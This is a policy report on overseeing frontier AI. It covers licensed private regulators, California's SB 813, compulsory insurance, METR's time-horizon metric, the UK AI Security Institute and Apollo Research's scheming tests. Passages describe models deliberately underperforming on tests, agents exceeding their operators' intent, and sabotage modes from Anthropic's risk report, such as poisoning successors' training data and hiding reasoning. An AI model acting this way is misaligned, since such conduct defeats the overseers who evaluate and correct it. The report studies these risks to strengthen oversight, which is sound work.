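Regulators rarely compare company inspectors with their own in this way, and the result is mildly reassuring. But Boeing's staff knew about the comparison, and similar results could also mean that both teams missed the same faults. The test covered production, whereas the two crashes came from a design that the FAA had approved. There is less evidence on whether design approvals have improved, because Boeing develops few new aircraft.

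### What carries over to AI

In Gujarat, the same audit firms behaved well or badly depending on the rules they worked under, which is a reason not to rely too much on the good reputation of today's AI evaluators. AI evaluators can also depend on a developer without being paid by it, as METR does for access to unreleased models. Paying evaluators from a common fund would not fix this dependence, but a legal right of access or a public agency that assigns the evaluator probably would.

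The choice of evaluator matters more when its certificate has legal force. A developer that needed a certificate before releasing a model would have good reason to look for a lenient certifier, just as sellers of mortgage securities looked for generous raters. The certificate would also have to state what the evaluator did, because an evaluator that has only reviewed a developer's safety procedures knows little about the model, as TÜV knew little about the gel.

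Random assignment would be harder to copy for AI. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, and each visit took about a day. But few organizations can evaluate a frontier model well, and they need time to learn how a developer's systems work. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year for industries where learning about a client is expensive, which would suit AI better than reassigning evaluators every year.

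The biggest difference between pollution audits and AI evaluations is in the re-checks. The colleges in Gujarat could return to the same chimney with the same equipment, and the law set a limit for dust of 150 milligrams per cubic meter. Some claims about AI can also be re-checked. A second evaluator can rerun a benchmark, or check the logs to see whether a safeguard was switched on, if the developer has kept the logs and the exact version of the model. But two honest evaluators can still get different scores if one is better at drawing out what the model can do. And there is no agreed numerical limit for, say, how often a model may deceive the people supervising it.

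A claim that an AI model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe is a forecast from thin data, like an AAA rating on a new kind of mortgage security. Nobody can check it by repeating a measurement. The bad mortgage ratings were exposed within a few years because the mortgages defaulted in large numbers. Waiting for a similar record of AI catastrophes would be an unacceptable way to learn which evaluators were right.

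So a regulator could not pay AI evaluators for accuracy on the most important questions. It could have other experts review a sample of the evaluators' work and judge whether the evidence supports the conclusions, roughly as the PCAOB does with accounting firms, whose clients still choose and pay them. That would catch skipped tests and careless reasoning, but would be less likely to catch a mistake the whole field shares. Insurers, who would lose money if an evaluator were too lenient, are another possible check.

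Making evaluators more honest would also not be enough by itself. In Gujarat, the plants that cut their pollution were the ones that could expect severe punishment. Plants slightly over the limit mostly carried on as before, even though the Board was getting more accurate reports about them too.

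## The proposal to license private AI regulators, 2019 to 2026

The most detailed plan for giving private AI evaluators legal power is the regulatory market. The government would set the level of safety it wants and license private regulators to achieve it, and AI companies, including Anthropic, would have to buy the regulators' services. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, first circulated the idea in December 2019. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026), published in the law journal *Jurimetrics*, gives the full version.

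Hadfield and Clark think governments move too slowly and have too few engineers to write technical rules for AI. In practice, lawmakers leave the details to standards bodies such as ISO, whose committees consist mostly of industry experts. Under ISO's standard for managing AI, a business is to adopt objectives such as fairness but decides for itself what they require. Hadfield and Clark object that elected governments should decide how much risk or bias to accept, because that is a political question. They would leave only the methods to private firms, and they hope a guaranteed market would attract investment in better methods.

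### How a regulatory market would work

Their main example for frontier AI is the risk that someone uses a model to make a biological weapon:

1. The government sets the outcome. Here it might be high confidence that a model does not help terrorists produce certain toxins, even when skilled attackers try to get around its safeguards.
2. Testing companies apply for licenses. A government group of experts judges whether their methods achieve the outcome, and decides what "high confidence" means as the science improves.
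3. By a date announced in advance, every frontier developer must sign a paid contract with a licensed company.
4. Developers choose among the licensed companies by cost and efficiency, and can switch.
5. The government keeps checking the private regulators' results. It can suspend a license, attach conditions to it or revoke it.

The private regulator could have great power over its client, partly from their contract and partly from the government, which would authorize the regulator to impose requirements and collect fines. It could write rules and monitor whether the client follows them. A private regulator of self-driving cars, for instance, might demand the cars' driving data and even modify their software. These powers reach the fifth level, orders and penalties. Under the private nondelegation doctrine, an American version would probably need a government agency that could decide each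 penalty from scratch.

A developer's main protection is that it can switch regulators if its current one is too slow or expensive, whereas a stockbroker has no alternative to FINRA. The developer would still be required to have a regulator, and a government would need some way to enforce this. Another of Hadfield's proposals, a national registry of frontier models with penalties for businesses that buy unregistered ones, might help (Hadfield, 2026, *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*). If the government suspended a model's registration, its commercial customers would have to stop using it.

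### Ball's voluntary version

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Dean Ball (2025) took Hadfield and Clark's idea but made it voluntary. Ball was then a fellow at Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent checks on AI. Under "private governance", a government commission would license several private bodies, each with its own safety standards. A developer could apply to one for a certificate and would then face a yearly audit. The private body could withdraw the certificate but would have no power over a developer that never applied.

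Developers would apply for the certificate because it would protect them from some tort claims, in which injured people sue for compensation. Ball's proposal would cover claims over other people's misuse of a certified model. If a criminal used the model to defraud someone, for example, the victim could not recover the money from the developer. The protection would not apply if the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, or if the harm came from the developer's own use of a model, such as a model escaping from an internal test and defrauding strangers.

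Ball compares AI to the telephone network. Victims of phone fraud can't sue the phone company, and Ball thinks that making AI developers liable for everything people do with a general-purpose technology would let judges and juries with no expertise set the first real safety standards. But AI developers have more control over misuse than phone companies, which can do little about what their customers say. Developers can train a model to refuse a request and can watch for misuse. Ball also acknowledges that many industries protected from this kind of liability are among the most heavily regulated in the country.

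To stop developers from choosing the most lenient certifier, Ball would tie their legal protection to the certifier's license. If the commission revoked a private certifier's license for negligence, every developer it had certified would lose that protection, including those that had done nothing wrong. The commission might be reluctant to revoke a license, though, because doing so could expose several large companies to lawsuits at once. Ball calls revocation "a blunt instrument" and would reserve it for serious misconduct.

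### The liability shield in SB 813

Fathom turned private governance into model legislation and later called the certifiers independent verification organizations (IVOs). It sponsored a California bill, SB 813, by state senator Jerry McNerney. Under the March 2025 version, the state attorney general would have designated private bodies to certify AI models and applications. A developer sued over an injury or property damage could have defended itself by showing that the model was certified at the time.

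This shield was broader than Ball's. It covered injuries from ordinary malfunctions as well as misuse, and the only exception was for intentional misconduct, so a reckless developer might have kept its protection.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025), a staff analysis of the bill, explained why California law disfavors such immunity. A company that can't be sued has less reason to be careful, and the people it injures have to bear the cost themselves. The staff also pointed out several problems with the certifiers:

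- Fathom hoped to become one, and thought only a handful of organizations would qualify.
- Applicants would audit their own independence from the AI industry.
- The attorney general could approve or reject an applicant's plan but could not change it.

The attorney general could revoke a designation if, for example, a certified model caused significant harm. Revocation would not help the person already hurt, because the liability shield depended on whether the model was certified when the injury happened.

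The Reason Foundation's *California's Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety* praised the original bill as a predictable way to manage risk without heavy regulation. But the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it, as did the Consumer Attorneys of California, who represent people suing companies. The Judiciary Committee still approved it 10 to 0.

McNerney then weakened the shield. According to BillTrack50, an amended version created a "rebuttable presumption": a court would assume a certified developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person showed otherwise. The injured person already has to prove carelessness in an ordinary negligence case, so the presumption protected developers much less than the original shield. The bill stalled in May 2025.

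When the proposal returned in January 2026, it no longer included the liability provision. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *California AI Standards and Safety Commission* (2026) describes a bill in which a state commission would designate IVOs to certify models. TechNet, an association of technology companies, complained that the bill now lacked clear incentives. The complaint was reasonable, since developers no longer had much legal reason to seek certification. Governor Newsom signed a later version in September 2026, a few months after Virginia ordered a study of the IVO model.

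### When leniency pays

All these schemes depend on the government's willingness to revoke licenses. Suppose a private regulator would gain $5 million by going easy on a client to win a contract renewal. If the government caught the regulator and revoked its license, the regulator would lose $40 million in future profits. Leniency would be profitable on average unless the chance of losing the license were above 5/40, or 12.5%.

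The answer changes a lot with the assumptions:

| Invented case | Gain from leniency | Value of the license | Leniency pays if the chance of losing the license is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | $5 million | $40 million | 12.5% |
| Competition halves the license's value | $5 million | $20 million | 25% |
| One client supplies half the regulator's profits | $20 million | $40 million | 50% |
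| The government assigns clients | $1 million | $40 million | 2.5% |

Hadfield and Clark want regulators to compete so that they keep improving their methods and cutting their costs. But stronger price competition makes each license less profitable, so a regulator has less to lose if its license is revoked. Frontier AI also has so few developers that a regulator could hardly afford to lose one as a client. Hadfield and Clark accept that two or three companies probably could not support a competitive market of regulators.

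A regulator caught being lenient may also keep its license. If the government notices one lenient review in four and revokes the license in 40% of those cases, the chance that a lenient review leads to revocation is only 10%, and leniency would still be profitable in the starting case.

A government could catch a lax regulator of self-driving cars by comparing its clients' accident rates with those of other companies. There is no such record for AI catastrophes, so the government would have to judge regulators by their methods, and a regulator could more easily dispute that judgment.

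The calculation leaves out reputation and professional pride, which would keep some regulators honest at much lower odds. It also leaves out other ways a company could get a friendly regulator. *Both eyes open* (2023), a mathematical model of regulatory markets, raises the question of whether AI companies would buy the start-ups that regulate them.

### Compulsory insurance instead of licenses

Gabriel Weil, a law professor and fellow at the Institute for Law & AI, argues in *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (2026) that the fear of losing a license would be too weak to keep IVOs strict. He expects developers to shop for the most lenient IVO, as sellers of mortgage securities shopped for ratings. To stop this, the government would need experts who could second-guess an IVO's technical judgments and stand up to powerful companies. Weil says a government with such experts would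 have much less reason to use IVOs.

Weil's objection goes a little too far. Checking a sample of someone's work, as the PCAOB does with accounting firms, usually takes fewer people than doing all of it. Hadfield and Clark similarly argue that a government could watch five or ten private regulators instead of 1,000 companies. They concede that it would still need its own experts and a proper budget, and they blame underfunded FAA oversight for part of what went wrong at Boeing. But this approach saves staff only when there are many companies to regulate. A government might need almost as many people to oversee the regulators of five frontier developers as to examine the developers directly, so Weil's objection is strongest for the companies that worry people most.

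Weil proposes requiring AI developers to carry liability insurance. The insurer would pay for harm the developer causes, up to the policy's limit, so it would lose money if it judged the developer too generously. If it was too strict, it would lose the client to a competitor. The government would set the minimum coverage and check that insurers could pay claims, and it could do both without knowing which models are safe.

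Policies would run for a year and cover the whole company. The insurer would set the premium from evidence such as safety tests, training compute and how widely the developer's models are used, and would charge more when a model was hard to evaluate. A major new training run or a decision to let anyone download a model would trigger a new assessment. The insurer could also make coverage conditional on fixing a problem. Since a developer could not lawfully operate without coverage, refusal by every insurer would have about the same effect as being refused a certificate.

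Third-party evaluators would still have work, because insurers could hire them to examine developers. The evaluators would then answer to a client that wants an accurate report. Insurers would need this help to set premiums. A commentary in Fortune (2026) argued that there is no independent way to tell a frontier developer with excellent safety practices from one with mediocre ones.

Weil's best historical example is Underwriters Laboratories (UL), whose safety mark appears on billions of products. Supporters of IVOs often cite it as a successful private certifier. But UL began in 1894 with the backing of fire insurers, who wanted honest tests of electrical equipment because they paid when buildings burned. Manufacturers pay for the tests today. Weil thinks this still works because the people who buy a toaster are usually the ones it might burn, so they want the mark to be reliable. A company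 that buys an AI service may care much less about a cyberattack on somebody else.

Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, had already warned California that insurance probably would not work unless developers were liable for harm. Weil's plan therefore conflicts with the liability shield in the early version of SB 813, which would have removed many of the claims an insurer would otherwise have to pay.

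### Pricing a catastrophe

Insurers have covered new technologies with little data, including satellite launches before there was a history of losses and nuclear reactors before any had melted down. Weil says they can cover AI disasters without knowing the exact odds, as long as they can set a price at which they are willing to sell the coverage.

For the largest disasters, though, the insurer does not pay most of the cost. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an AI developer has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion in damage, and that its policy pays at most $10 billion. The expected damage is $1 billion a year, but the insurer's expected payout is $10 million, so the premium would reflect about 1% of the expected damage. Weil accepts this and says that an insurer has no more at stake in such cases than a paid auditor.

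Weil suggests several additions for these risks. Insurers would have to disclose their risk assessments and would be liable for false ones. All frontier developers could share the cost of a catastrophe that any of them caused, much as the owners of American nuclear reactors must contribute after an accident at any reactor. The government could cover losses above some limit, as it does for terrorism. Courts could award punitive damages after near misses, based on the catastrophe that nearly happened.

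Trout (2024) doubts that punitive damages would make companies more careful about disasters that cause many losses at once, because companies might find it safer to invest in good lawyers. Trout also looks to the government as insurer of last resort, a role it has played for other uninsurable risks. But if taxpayers cover the worst losses, the developer and its insurer have less reason to prevent them, unless they pay for the protection in proportion to the risk.

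Weil also replies that the same precautions, such as better security against model theft and stronger containment during tests, often prevent both small and large harms. But an insurer worried about ordinary claims might not insist on expensive tests for biological weapons, because those tests might never affect its payouts. Insurance would therefore probably improve everyday safety more than reduce the chance of catastrophe, and Weil wants public oversight to continue for the extreme risks.

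### Taking the choice away from developers

A simpler way to prevent developers from shopping for lenient regulators is to have someone else choose the regulator, as Gujarat did with its pollution auditors. With the invented numbers above, this reduces the gain from leniency so much that a 3% chance of losing the license would be enough to deter it. A common fund could also pay the regulators. According to Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, Anthropic's 2026 policy framework calls for pooled funding and for safeguards against developers shopping for lenient evaluators.

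But a developer that can't choose its regulator also can't leave a slow or incompetent one. The government would have to find and replace bad regulators itself, and Hadfield and Clark had hoped competition would do part of that work.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Frontier AI Framework* (August 2026) would rely on private regulators even less. The government itself would examine each large developer from the start, testing its models and inspecting its safety practices. Accredited private verifiers might help later, but only the government could impose binding consequences. This would avoid the nondelegation problem and most of the conflicts of interest, but it would require the government to recruit the technical staff that Hadfield and Clark doubt it can attract.

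Fathom has partly moved away from a voluntary market. In June 2026, after two members of Congress released a draft federal bill that included licensed IVOs, Fathom said that checks for catastrophic risks, such as cyberattacks and loss of control over AI, should be compulsory. It would keep checks voluntary for ordinary injuries and property damage, and it acknowledged that a competitive market suits voluntary checks better than compulsory ones.

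## Voluntary model tests and their effect on public and policy opinion, 2023 to 2026

While academics and lawmakers debated licenses and insurance, evaluators were already testing frontier models with the developers' permission. They had no power to act on what they found, so any effect came from informing and persuading others. Some of their findings have reached senators and a prime minister, but showing that a finding changed a decision is much harder than showing that a politician repeated it.

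### The first tests, on GPT-4 and Claude

ARC Evals, a team at the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, was the best-known outside tester in 2023. It examined early versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. One concern was that GPT-4 might seek power, for example by acquiring money or computing power without human help.

OpenAI gave ARC's team several early versions of GPT-4 but not the released version, which could handle longer inputs and was better at solving problems. The team also couldn't fine-tune the model (train it further on particular tasks), though doing so might have revealed abilities that ordinary prompts missed. OpenAI acknowledged in its documentation that ARC would need to fine-tune and test the final model itself before anyone could reliably judge the risk.

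ARC Evals became an independent nonprofit in December 2023 and took the name METR. To correct confusion about whether it was an auditor, it published *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, where it wrote that it should not be considered to have audited GPT-4 or Claude. METR had worked under a nondisclosure agreement and had no right or duty to report its findings to anyone outside the companies. The companies had not formally committed to considering its results before release. METR called the tests informal pilots or research collaborations that did not provide "meaningful oversight".

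ARC Evals therefore had the second level of power, access by agreement, but lacked the first, the freedom to publish. An outsider with a paid account could have said more publicly.

The terms have improved since then. METR's policy is now to publish a model's score once the model is public and METR trusts the estimate, and in June 2026 it published a summary of its pre-release evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It has also reviewed developers' risk reports since October 2025. According to its *Updates*, METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. But METR argued in January 2025 that testing before release is not an adequate way to manage AI risk, because a model can be dangerous before its public release.

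### The UK's AI Security Institute

Britain founded its institute in November 2023, after commitments made at that month's AI summit at Bletchley Park. It was the first government body of its kind and was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. In its first year it tested several models before release and began joint tests with its US counterpart, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

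The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes a tiered system for fitting tests into a developer's release schedule. Automated tests come first and take one to two weeks, including quality checks and a report. If they turn up something worrying or surprising, staff try harder to draw out the model's abilities and look closely at individual successes and failures. The deepest tier can include uplift studies and takes several weeks. The institute also thought the science was too immature for evaluators to certify a model as safe, which is a problem for the licensing schemes because they need someone to do roughly that.

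The AI Security Institute also compares models over time, in its Frontier AI Trends Report and in separate studies. In one of these, it found that two recent open-weight models, which anyone can download, were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. If that is right, stopping the release of a closed model would delay public access to its level of hacking ability by well under a year.

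The institute has no legal right to see any model, and *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) describes how fragile its position is. In September 2026 the White House asked frontier developers to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews. The institute regained access after 17 days. The developers had no dispute with the institute, so a better relationship with them would not have helped. A British law requiring access might not have helped much either, since the companies would have faced conflicting demands from two governments.

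In *Artificial intelligence update*, a statement to Parliament, Britain's AI minister, Narayan (2026), listed the institute with OpenAI and Anthropic among the organizations whose AI agents had gone beyond what their operators intended that summer. The institute had deliberately given its agents internet access. It stopped the relevant work, investigated and published the results. Testing for dangerous behavior requires giving models some freedom to misbehave, so a law that gave evaluators more access should probably also set security standards for them.

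### Plans to give the institute a legal basis

In an October 2026 speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) compared the present with 1833, when Britain created a factory inspectorate because earlier laws protecting child workers had achieved little without anyone to enforce them. The inspectorate started with four inspectors for thousands of mills. The AI Security Institute already has over a hundred technical experts, but it lacks the legal right of entry that the mill inspectors had.

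*Guardrails for growth*, published by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee on November 18, 2026, lists ten gaps in Britain's approach, including the lack of statutory powers for model access and the lack of a "power to stop".

The government had already proposed an amendment to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill on October 19. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the purpose is to understand how AI-related security incidents happen and prevent repeats, with consultation and more detailed rules to follow. Smith (2026), a critic, argues in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that the clause goes much further and would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, order them to run tests and impose sanctions if they refused. If an energy company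 used a model, for instance, the law could treat the model's developer as a critical supplier.

That would take Britain from the second level of power to the fifth. The government, not the institute, would hold the powers, though ministers could presumably rely on the institute's staff. On November 30 the government was still promising to pass the bill.

Smith objects that Britain depends on foreign models and that regulation already delays them. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, a think tank, which found that developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU, compared with the US. Britain had no such testing power when those delays happened, so they are weak evidence of what the clause would do. But they suggest that developers will sometimes release models later in a smaller market, which limits how much any one country can demand.

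### How METR's time horizon works

The time horizon is probably the best-known number any evaluator has produced. It is the length of task that a model completes with a given probability, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled person takes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method.

METR has over a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It pays professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do them as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. (If one person took one hour and another took four, the geometric mean is two hours.) For some tasks it has only an estimate of the time. METR then runs the model six times on each task and checks whether the model got any of its scores by cheating.

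Next, METR fits a logistic curve to the results. This S-shaped curve falls from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones. It uses the logarithm of task length, so going from one hour to two counts as the same step as going from eight to sixteen. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

Suppose a model has a 2-hour horizon and a slope of 0.6 per doubling. Then its chance of completing a task that is *d* doublings longer than its horizon is:

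1 / (1 + e^(0.6 × *d*))

An 8-hour task is two doublings longer than a 2-hour task. So the chance is 1 / (1 + e^1.2), or 1 / 4.32, which is about 23%. The same curve gives these chances for other tasks:

| Time the task takes a skilled person | Model's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 77% |
| 1 hour | 65% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 4 hours | 35% |
| 8 hours | 23% |
| 16 hours | 14% |

The horizon is much shorter if the model has to be reliable. METR (2026) gives the horizon for any success rate *p* as *h* × (1/*p* − 1)^(1/β), where *h* is the 50% horizon and β expresses the slope. A slope of 0.6 per doubling is a β of about 0.87, so the model in this example has an 80% horizon of 24 minutes and a 99% horizon of about 36 seconds.

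METR does not publish 99% horizons. METR (2026) estimates that doing so would require about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, almost all of them free of errors. If errors made 2% of the tasks impossible, even a perfect model would score only 98%, and its measured 99% horizon would be zero.

The time horizon measures how hard a task is, though people often misread it as the length of time a model can work alone. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A model's chance of success also varies among tasks near its horizon. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

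### How fast the horizon is growing

In March 2025 METR reported that the horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The horizon was two seconds for GPT-2, from 2019, and about 50 minutes for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025.

In January 2026 METR released a revised set of tasks, Time Horizon 1.1, and estimated that the horizon had doubled about every 131 days since 2023. That is about sevenfold growth a year, compared with a little over threefold at the earlier rate. A commentary, *METR Time Horizons*, put the current pace at tenfold a year. It contrasts this pace with the years before 2024, so its figure may be higher because it starts later. It predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once developers were spending a sizable share of their computing budgets on reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and could no longer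 increase that share so quickly.

That prediction is hard to check with METR's data because the newest models are too good for the test. Most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, according to METR (2026). The revised set has more long tasks, but METR (2026) conceded that it still has relatively few that are difficult for the latest models. In May 2026 METR added an early result for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. By mid-August it had published nothing newer, and several recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, had no score.

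METR's time horizon estimates also have wide error bars. It estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, but the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, as the newsletter Understanding AI pointed out. At METR's doubling time, that range covers about 16 months of progress. METR's David Rein wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." In March 2026, METR corrected a statistical mistake that had affected its published estimates.

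Ranking two recent models by their horizons is a bad idea with this much noise, but the noise matters less for the long-run trend. The horizon grew more than 20,000-fold from GPT-2 to Opus 4.6, so a three- or fourfold error at the top end would not erase the growth.

A more serious criticism is that the tasks are narrow. *How to game the METR plot* criticized an earlier version for having only six tasks in the two-to-four-hour range, most of them cybersecurity contests. A developer could raise its model's score by training on such contests, even if the model got no better at other work. The new tasks partly address this problem. METR also found similar exponential growth in other kinds of work, although the horizons were very different.

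METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs, because they are self-contained and a computer can grade them. The agents METR tested did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when the grading covered the overall quality of the work. The people METR times are also new to each project, so they are slower than an employee who already knows the code. An 8-hour horizon therefore does not mean that a model can do an experienced programmer's daily work. Projects that take people months usually involve working with others, which METR's tasks leave out, so even METR is unsure what a horizon of several months would mean.

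### Who has used the time horizon

One journalist, writing in *Understanding AI*, thinks the chart of time horizons, and Opus 4.6's score in particular, did a lot to create the impression that progress was accelerating. No survey supports this.

The evidence is firmer for individual forecasters. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* revisits a prediction that the leading horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of 2026. Opus 4.6 reached about half of that in February, two and a half months after the previous version, and the post concludes that the forecast was too low. The finding did change its author's mind, but the author follows AI closely, already knew the measurement was noisy, and did not take the number literally.

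There is less evidence about lawmakers. METR's president testified to a US Senate subcommittee on September 30, 2026, but *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (Painter, 2026) dealt mainly with the Hugging Face break-in and how to anticipate similar incidents. The invitation shows that senators wanted METR's expertise, not that the time horizon had persuaded them.

### Apollo Research and scheming

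Apollo Research specializes in studying scheming. Its chief executive, Hobbhahn (2026), describes scheming in *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate* as models knowingly deceiving people to pursue their own goals while hiding their abilities and intentions. For instance, a model might deliberately do badly on a test because it has worked out that its developer would restrict it if it scored well.

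Developers have published Apollo's results for years in system cards, the documents that accompany a new model. According to the Foresight Institute's *Marius Hobbhahn*, the results appear in the cards for seven or more models, from OpenAI's o1 to Claude Opus 4.6. This shows that developers took the tests seriously enough to run and report them. It doesn't show that a result ever delayed a release, and a system card usually comes out after the developer has decided to release the model.

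The results can be hard to interpret. Apollo has worked with OpenAI to study scheming in its reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. In an interview published by 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, Hobbhahn read out some of this thinking, which included phrases such as "disclaim vantage" and "overshadow intangible", and asked the interviewer whether the model had schemed. Specialists can't always tell, and a senator reading a one-line summary won't be able to either.

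Hobbhahn, who testified at the same Senate hearing as Painter, warned that the tools for detecting misaligned AI are getting less effective and proposed four steps in response. Hobbhahn also had to use a developer's figures to show how fast AI was advancing. One figure was that Claude could make the code for training a small model run 3 times faster in May 2025 and 52 times faster in April 2026.

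*Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that the Hugging Face incident loomed over the hearing. The subcommittee's chairman, Senator Josh Hawley, said OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had declined to appear. Hawley proposed liability as the remedy: "if you break it, you pay for it." Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) describes him as pitching upcoming liability legislation, against the views of much of the Republican Party and the White House.

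Liability for damage was a natural response to a break-in and didn't require anyone to believe in scheming. The incident probably did more than Apollo's research to bring the hearing about. The earlier research may have made Apollo an obvious witness once senators were worried, and it gave them a way to think about why an agent might misbehave. But clear evidence of influence would be a bill that adopted one of Hobbhahn's four steps, or a senator who said the research had changed their position.

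### The UK institute and the prime minister

In May 2026 the UK institute published a measure much like METR's. The institute found that the length of cybersecurity tasks that frontier models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, and that the most recent models were well ahead of that trend. Narayan repeated the finding in the September statement to Parliament.

The minister used the finding mostly as a citation for the general point that AI was advancing quickly. Most of the statement was about the summer's incidents and the government's response to them, and the minister might well have announced the same measures without the finding.

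The institute's letter to the prime minister is a much better example of influence. On November 29, 2026, its directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, warned in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) also quotes the letter as saying there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems.

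Burnham read from the letter to a committee of MPs the next day. Asked about talks with the AI companies, he said the intervention had come from those conversations, from the institute and from other leaders (transcript in Byrne, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, 2026). He also proposed four principles for an international agreement, including that independent experts, possibly embedded in the companies, should check how developers manage risks. The same day, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) announced a new cabinet committee on AI, chaired by Burnham, and said the institute would publish details of new international standards for discussion.

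Burnham named the institute as one of the reasons for his decision, but the letter was not the only cause. He had promised in September to put AI at the top of Britain's agenda for its 2027 G20 presidency, had just spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and was responding to a cyberattack on the work and pensions ministry. The companies' executives were also calling for intervention, which made it easier for the government to agree.

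The warning was also a judgment that no single test could have produced. Burnham presumably trusted it because the institute had spent three years testing models. But the institute also has a direct route to ministers that private evaluators lack. According to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), Leung also became security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce that September.

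The letter is an example of how caveats get lost. The directors wrote that they believed their conclusion "though remain highly uncertain", and Burnham read those words to the MPs. But the press release quoted Burnham as saying, without qualification, that "the world is approaching a dangerous tipping point".

METR has tried to address this problem by putting warnings next to its numbers and, in August 2025, publishing notes on how it communicates surprising or nuanced findings. This helps readers who visit the page. But a number is much easier to repeat than its confidence interval, so evaluators should probably expect people to quote the number alone and think about that before they publish it.

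### Who decides which risks get tested

Evaluators also affect policy by choosing what to measure. A minister can quote a doubling time for hacking tasks because someone built the tasks. A risk that is hard to turn into a graded test, such as people gradually handing important decisions to AI, is less likely to be measured and so may get less attention.

The evaluators' interests can affect these choices. Apollo, for example, sells a product called Watcher that monitors coding agents, so it could gain customers if companies worry more about agents misbehaving. That is a reason to want other groups to repeat the tests, but it doesn't make Apollo's findings wrong. People who think a problem is serious often try to sell a solution to it.

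The UK institute says it focuses on the risks with the greatest potential for harm, especially where government has expertise, as in national security. It draws on an international scientific report to identify these risks and reviews its choices regularly. Its list includes psychological harm and criminal misuse as well as weapons and loss of control. Ministers and MPs can press the institute to change its priorities.

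Nobody outside METR has that authority over it. METR prioritizes evaluations that help assess the risks of autonomous AI, and sometimes tests a model out of curiosity. It warns readers not to treat its published time horizons as a complete record of the most capable models.

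## From testing models to reviewing companies, October 2025 to May 2026

A time horizon describes one model's performance on one set of tasks. Whether that model could do serious damage also depends on which internal systems its developer lets it use, how closely staff monitor it, and how well they guard it against theft. In October 2025 METR published its first full review of a risk report, a document in which a developer sets out how large it believes a given risk from its models is, and why. By May 2026 METR was assessing four companies at once.

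The change came partly because developers were running out of hard tests. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 was too good for most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work, so Anthropic based its claim that the model could not automate AI research mainly on a survey of 16 employees. When no good test exists, a developer has to argue from other evidence, and an outsider can check that argument. METR also expected models to recognize artificial test scenarios, which would make good behavior in them weaker evidence.

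Testing a single model can also give the wrong impression of a company. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error. An auditor might examine a well-behaved public model while the developer's staff use another version with much broader permissions. The developer might connect the model to a new tool after the test. Or the public product might be secure while the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, are poorly protected. Someone who stole the weights could run the model without the product's safeguards.

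### The review of Anthropic's pilot report

In its pilot report on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, Anthropic argued that the risk of "sabotage" was very low but not negligible. Sabotage meant a model acting on its own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. The report described nine ways this might happen, such as a model poisoning the training data of its successors or manipulating decisions inside a government. Anthropic argued that Opus 4 was too unreliable at long, complex tasks to do such things, could not reliably hide its reasoning while attempting them, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

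METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes a process that ran from August 20 to publication in late October. Anthropic gave METR the full text of its report, a critical review by an internal team, samples of data from its tests of Opus 4's behavior, and the evidence behind an earlier decision that the model had not crossed a threshold for autonomy. It also let METR talk to Apollo Research about what Apollo had seen when testing an early version of the model.

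METR then sent Anthropic a list of ten assumptions to confirm or deny, including that Anthropic had not trained the model to conceal a dangerous ability and that nobody had seen the model deliberately do badly on a test. METR asked Anthropic to share the list with its staff so that they could check what the company had told METR. Anthropic completed the list, but METR could not publish the answers.

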